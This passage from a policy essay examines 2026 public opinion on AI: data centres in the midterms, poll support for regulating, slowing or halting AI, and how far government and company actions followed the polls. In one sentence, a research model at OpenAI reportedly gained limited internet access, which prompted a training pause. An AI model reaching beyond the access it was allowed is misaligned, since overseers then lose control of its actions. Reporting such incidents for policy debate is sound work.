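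Brown's gains since 2024 also show no obvious bonus from the data centre ads. In 2024, Brown lost a different Ohio Senate seat by just under four points, while Republicans won the national House vote by nearly three. Brown's margin improved by about nine points over the next two years. The Democrats' national margin improved by about twelve if YouGov's pre-election figures were right, and by more if the polls understated Democrats. Brown might have gained even less without the ads, especially against $64 million of crypto money.

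### Both parties turned against data centres

Campaigns acted as if the issue mattered. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026) reports that campaigns and outside groups spent $311 million on ads mentioning AI data centres, in 137 races across 42 states. Democrats paid for $234 million of this and Republicans for $71 million. Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans had taken hard-line positions on data centres in their campaigns, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026).

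The advertising may have changed which party voters preferred on data centres. In a post-election survey by Hart Research, voters in battleground districts favoured Democrats on the issue by 21 points, whereas neither party had led in August. Climate Power, which commissioned or promoted the findings as part of its clean-energy campaign, credits the Democrats' arguments for the shift. But voters who had just turned against Republicans in general would probably have preferred Democrats on most issues, and the Rainey Center's polling found the two parties equally trusted on data centres, at 38% each.

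Reason reports that Democrats who led their advertising with data centres tended to do worse than those who didn't, which is evidence against its own thesis. Candidates in difficult seats may have been the most willing to try such ads, so this doesn't show that the ads backfired. Reason suggests that the message stopped working once Republicans adopted it too. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) had already noted in August that candidates in both parties were running ads against data centres.

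If Reason is right, counting changed votes misses part of the issue's influence. When both candidates oppose data centres, a voter who cares about them has no reason to switch, but the winner will have promised to restrict them. Researchers could also use precinct results to estimate how many votes changed. If data centres reduced support for Republicans, the party's vote share should have fallen more near proposed sites than in similar places without one. Near those sites, it should have fallen least where the Republican candidate opposed the project.

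Governors Greg Abbott of Texas and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, a Democrat, grew more sceptical of data centres as the election approached. Abbott lost to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised to halt new approvals, and Shapiro won another term.

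## What do people want done about AI, and has policy followed?

Most Americans want the government to regulate AI and companies to develop it more slowly, but fewer than a third would stop development until someone can check that it is safe. Governments and companies took small steps towards what the public wants in the autumn of 2026, but their timing and stated reasons suggest they were responding more to security scares and rivalry with China than to the polls. Public opinion has had its clearest effect where voters could decide directly, as in the local votes on data centres and police cameras.

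### From guardrails to a halt

The table lists demands from mildest to strongest. The third row comes from the Rutgers survey of online volunteers in July 2026, and the others come from the September Quinnipiac University Poll.

| Demand | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| The US should establish guardrails for AI | 91% | 7% |
| AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards, even if that slows development | 86% | 9% |
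| The government should regulate AI strictly, rather than minimally | 59% | 25% |
| AI companies should slow down | 47% | – |
| AI companies should stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated | 30% | – |

The 91% figure is the least informative, because "guardrails" could mean anything from labels on fake videos to a ban. The 86% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. The question mentions slower development as a drawback, but most Americans already think AI is developing too fast, so many of them would count that as a benefit.

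The last two rows come from a single question with four options. People who want companies to stop would presumably prefer a slowdown to no change, so 77% want at least a slowdown. That is more than the 59% who want strict regulation, although regulation sounds milder. Some people may have been drawn to the alternative in the Rutgers question, minimal regulation "to promote innovation", and 16% took neither side. Others may want companies to slow down but doubt that the government can make them. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports that 63% of registered voters lacked faith in the government's ability to regulate AI properly.

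Support for a halt depends heavily on how the question is asked. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey, just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause until safety is proven. Nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development, so more than a third must have supported both. When Quinnipiac made people choose, more preferred slowing down than stopping. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans want to slow development but not stop it. The 30% figure is therefore the better estimate of how many people prefer a halt, while the institute's figure for a pause is closer to the number who would accept one.

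People are stricter about some uses of AI than about AI in general. Fewer than one in ten respondents to a Rutgers survey would let AI decide by itself who gets a job, a loan, a college place, parole or an earlier medical procedure. Between 45% and 54%, depending on the decision, wanted no AI involvement. About three-quarters wanted employers, companies and schools to disclose when AI evaluates people, and fewer than 6% disagreed. A disclosure rule would cost little and wouldn't slow the technology, so it is probably the easiest of these demands to meet.

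### How fast is too fast?

Polls on the pace of development give similar results. The table includes AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) and Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026).

| Survey in 2026 | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, February | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
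| YouGov, May (opt-in panel) | 71% | 27% | 2% | – |
| AP-NORC, September | 64% | 27% | 8% | – |

Only Pew's figures include people who weren't sure. Without them, 75% of its respondents thought AI was advancing too quickly. These polls show no surge in demand for a slower pace during the year, which matters when judging whether that demand caused the autumn's policy changes.

A September poll of 1,502 registered voters produced a lower figure, with half saying AI was moving too fast (Gold, 2026, *The public wants a say in AI development*). The poll was for a new group founded by Alex Bores, the AI safety candidate who lost a New York primary in June and would presumably have welcomed a higher number. The same voters ranked AI last among 13 issues they cared about, another sign that it is a low priority for the public.

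Democrats and Republicans disagree more about the pace of AI development than about the rules for it. In AP-NORC's poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too fast, but similar shares of both parties wanted the government to keep AI under human control and protect workers. Ortutay and Sanders report that about eight in ten adults called each of those goals extremely or very important. About half said the same about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China.

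### When a question mentions China, prices or medicine

Most voters seem unpersuaded by the argument, often made by opponents of regulation, that strict rules would let China take the lead in AI. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that eight in ten preferred careful development to manage risks, while two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Few people would choose to be careless, so the wording of the question probably inflated support for caution.

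*Voters Prioritize AI Safety* (Swartz, 2026) reports an April survey in which Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters to choose between stricter AI rules and keeping America's lead over China. A majority chose stricter rules, and more Republicans favoured regulation than opposed it. Swartz gives no percentages, so it is hard to tell how much the mention of China reduced support for regulation. An earlier survey by the same firm found that most voters also wanted to preserve the American lead and slow China's progress.

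Rivalry seems to matter more for weapons, since most Americans would support developing autonomous ones if other countries developed them first. People may see an enemy's weapon as a direct threat, but a lead in AI as a matter of prestige or profit. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 43% called it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI, while 22% said it was not too important or not important at all. The share calling it extremely or very important was 26% among adults under 30 and 56% among those 65 and over.

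Pollsters have mostly asked about price rises caused by AI, rather than by regulating it. Support for a local data centre fell when Politico's question mentioned a higher energy bill, and only 14% of people surveyed by the Annenberg Public Policy Center said AI would have a positive effect on household utility costs. Mentioning prices may therefore increase support for limits on AI, unless pollsters tell people that the limits themselves would make something more expensive.

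A slowdown would probably meet most resistance in medicine. More than half of the people in the Annenberg survey expected AI to benefit medical research, a far higher share than for any other area in the survey. None of these polls included a question about whether people would accept later cures in return for slower development. A pollster could test the effect of such trade-offs by putting the same question about a pause to four random groups, each with a different consequence attached: none, a lost lead over China, a higher monthly bill, or a five-year delay to a cancer drug. Until someone does this, the majorities for slowing down show what people want when they see little downside.

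### President Trump's change of tone

On 14 September 2026 President Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*. Leaders of AI companies were asking for a slowdown so regulation could catch up, but Trump resisted because China might gain an advantage.

Three weeks later President Trump announced an AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*). In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they didn't leave the country far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*). But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", though he accepted that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management (Bloomberg, *Trump warns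 against robust regulations*).

Public opinion gave Trump a reason to soften his stance on AI. In late September, five weeks before the midterm elections, an AP-NORC poll found that only 31% of adults approved of his handling of AI. "Guardrails" was a safe word to use because hardly anyone objects to them.

Other causes fit the timing better. Most Americans had thought AI was moving too fast since at least February, so public opinion alone can't explain why the president changed tone in October. OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk*. Putting an intelligence chief in charge also suggests that the White House saw AI as a security problem. If voters had been the main influence, the heavy Republican losses on 3 November should have pushed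 Trump further towards regulation, but he restated his opposition to it. Public opinion may have affected what the president said, but there is little sign that it changed the policy.

### Congress and the states

The main fight in Washington has been over whether federal law should override state AI laws. Supporters say companies can't follow 50 sets of rules and the burden would help China. Opponents say Congress would remove the states' protections without providing adequate ones of its own.

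In May 2025 the House voted to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the measure. In December Trump issued an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

The Senate voted in line with public opinion, but many Republican governors and state attorneys general had also lobbied to keep their states' laws. The vote therefore can't show whether voters or these powerful allies influenced senators more.

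The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* describes a confidential draft of Anthropic's own bill, which Politico published in October 2026. Under the draft, the government could have blocked a model only by proving to a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic admitted that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Anthropic responded quickly to a small group of informed critics, in a debate that most voters had probably never heard of.

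States have gone further than Congress. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill on the safety of advanced AI in September 2024, although polls, some paid for by the bill's supporters, had found majorities in favour. A year later Newsom signed a narrower law that makes large developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents. New York followed in December 2025.

A majority supported both Californian bills, so opinion alone can't explain why the first failed and the second passed. The second asked less of companies, followed the advice of an expert group that Newsom had set up, and had Anthropic's endorsement. Across 39 issues, the political scientists Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips found in *The Democratic Deficit in the States* that state policy matched the majority view only about half the time. The match was better on issues that got more public attention, so AI's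 low salience probably weakens the public's influence.

### Britain's call for an international agreement

In a speech on 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on all countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned in the speech, which Downing Street published as *We need to draw a line in the sand*, that AI might soon start improving itself without human direction. Burnham wants to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of incidents and independent checks.

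In a 2025 survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, 72% of Britons said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% two years earlier. This demand was mainly for domestic laws, and in September a parliamentary committee had asked for a British AI bill. But Burnham chose to put international principles first, as Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*.

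Security concerns are a more likely trigger for the speech. Six days earlier, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. Voters' worries made it politically safe for Burnham to act, but they don't explain the date or why he chose an international agreement over a law.

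### The companies' proposals to pace development

Two leading AI companies made proposals on the same day as Burnham. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. (Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data.) He said Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

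OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* reports that they suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text.

Critics doubt that either plan would slow AI development much. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'*, forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. This is far less than six weeks, presumably because smaller-scale research would continue during the delay. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic objected to OpenAI's metric in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, arguing that perplexity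 misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate.

Others question the motives of AI companies and their leaders. Brockman helps to fund Leading the Future, the political network that wants light regulation. A statement organised by the Center for AI Safety in November called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" because the company warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it. By contrast, a group of subscribers sued four AI companies in September, alleging that their leaders' support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors. The Associated Press covers the case in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*.

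The companies have an interest in calming a public that distrusts them, especially as Anthropic was preparing to sell shares. But the proposals came four weeks after the election and addressed technical worries. Amodei gave security and alignment (making models reliably pursue the goals people intend) as the reasons for the delay, and said that no incident had prompted it. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. If their leaders already knew this in November, it could explain the timing better than public opinion does. A company's stated reasons are weak evidence of its real ones, so settling the matter would take internal documents.

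### How much should public opinion count?

Whether policy should follow public opinion closely is disputed. The best argument that it should is based on consent. People can refuse to use a chatbot, but they can't opt out of a changed job market or a risk to human survival. Normally, someone who wants to expose others to a serious danger needs their permission, or at least the permission of a government they elected. Gold reports that voters in both parties told Bores's pollsters that the public, rather than Silicon Valley billionaires, should decide AI's future.

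Some reply that democracies obtain consent through elections and legislatures, not surveys, and that electricity and the internet were adopted without a public vote. They add that legislators can weigh one goal against another, while poll respondents can ask for safety, growth and a lead over China without having to choose. Those who want the public to have a say answer that elections convey public opinion poorly on an issue that few people vote on. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither party to do a good job on AI.

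Even people who used AI every day did badly on the Rutgers quiz about it. Some mistakes about AI bear directly on policy. Pew Research Center found that 36% of Americans think China is ahead in AI, while 12% think the United States is. Yet in December the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, that the best downloadable Chinese model was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models.

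Defenders of giving weight to public opinion reply that a patient doesn't need to understand surgery to decide whether an operation is worth the risk. This argument works for goals, such as how much danger to accept in return for faster growth, but less well for methods. A majority can be wrong about factual questions, such as whether a pause would reduce the danger or just move the research elsewhere. Public opinion therefore deserves a good deal of weight on whether to regulate and how cautiously, and less on the details.

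A majority can also support a policy that mostly harms other people. Slowing AI might not noticeably affect most people, but it might do serious harm to a patient waiting for a new drug or a town counting on a data centre's tax revenue. Polls give these people's answers the same weight as those of someone with a mild preference. The same objection applies to developing AI quickly, which concentrates losses on displaced workers and the neighbours of unwanted buildings. AI companies, which have the most money at stake, already get extra influence through lobbying and campaign spending. Compensating the people who bear concentrated losses is a better response than ignoring the majority.

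The people who might gain most from AI can't answer a poll, because they are not yet ill or not yet born. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, a one-year delay would mean 6 million more deaths. But future people would also lose everything if AI caused human extinction. With 8 billion people alive, a one-year delay would save more lives than it lost if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than about 0.08 percentage points (6 million ÷ 8 billion), even before counting anyone born later. Whether the interests of future people favor speed therefore depends on how much good AI would do and whether a delay would make it safer.

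Young adults are the closest pollsters can get to surveying future generations. They will live with the consequences longest, and they have become more wary of AI in recent years.

### What people conclude after deliberation

Citizens' assemblies partly address the problem of information. Organisers choose members of the public, usually at random within quotas for age, sex and similar traits. Participants hear from experts with different views, discuss the question for several days and make recommendations.

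In 2019, two British citizens' juries, each with 18 people, spent five days considering whether an AI system should be as accurate as possible or able to explain its decisions. Sabine van der Veer and colleagues report the results in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*. Jurors preferred accuracy for diagnosing strokes and matching donated kidneys to patients, but valued explanations at least as much as accuracy for screening job applicants and choosing offenders for rehabilitation. Similarly, few people surveyed by Rutgers wanted AI to decide on jobs or parole by itself, though they had not deliberated over the trade-off as the jurors had.

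The Ada Lovelace Institute's Citizens' Biometrics Council brought together 50 members of the British public in 2020 to discuss technologies such as facial recognition. They asked for stronger laws and an independent body to enforce them. In 2023 an 11-person People's Panel on AI, which followed the events around Britain's AI Safety Summit, recommended a global AI governance body that includes citizens.

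Deliberation can also make people more positive about AI. Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran a forum on chatbots in October 2023 with 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. By the end, larger shares in all four countries thought AI had a positive impact. Meta, which sells AI products, chose the topic. Participants were asked to consider how chatbots should behave rather than whether to build more powerful systems.

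These groups mostly accepted AI under conditions, much as more people in national polls prefer slowing AI down to stopping it. The demand for rules is therefore less likely to come only from ignorance. But all the groups except Meta's were small, and organisers can influence the outcome by choosing the experts and questions. None of the four was asked to decide whether companies should stop developing the most powerful AI, so their results don't show whether the share who want a halt, now 30%, would rise or fall after a week of evidence. An assembly on that question would need speakers from both sides, an organiser with no stake in the answer, and a government that had promised to respond.
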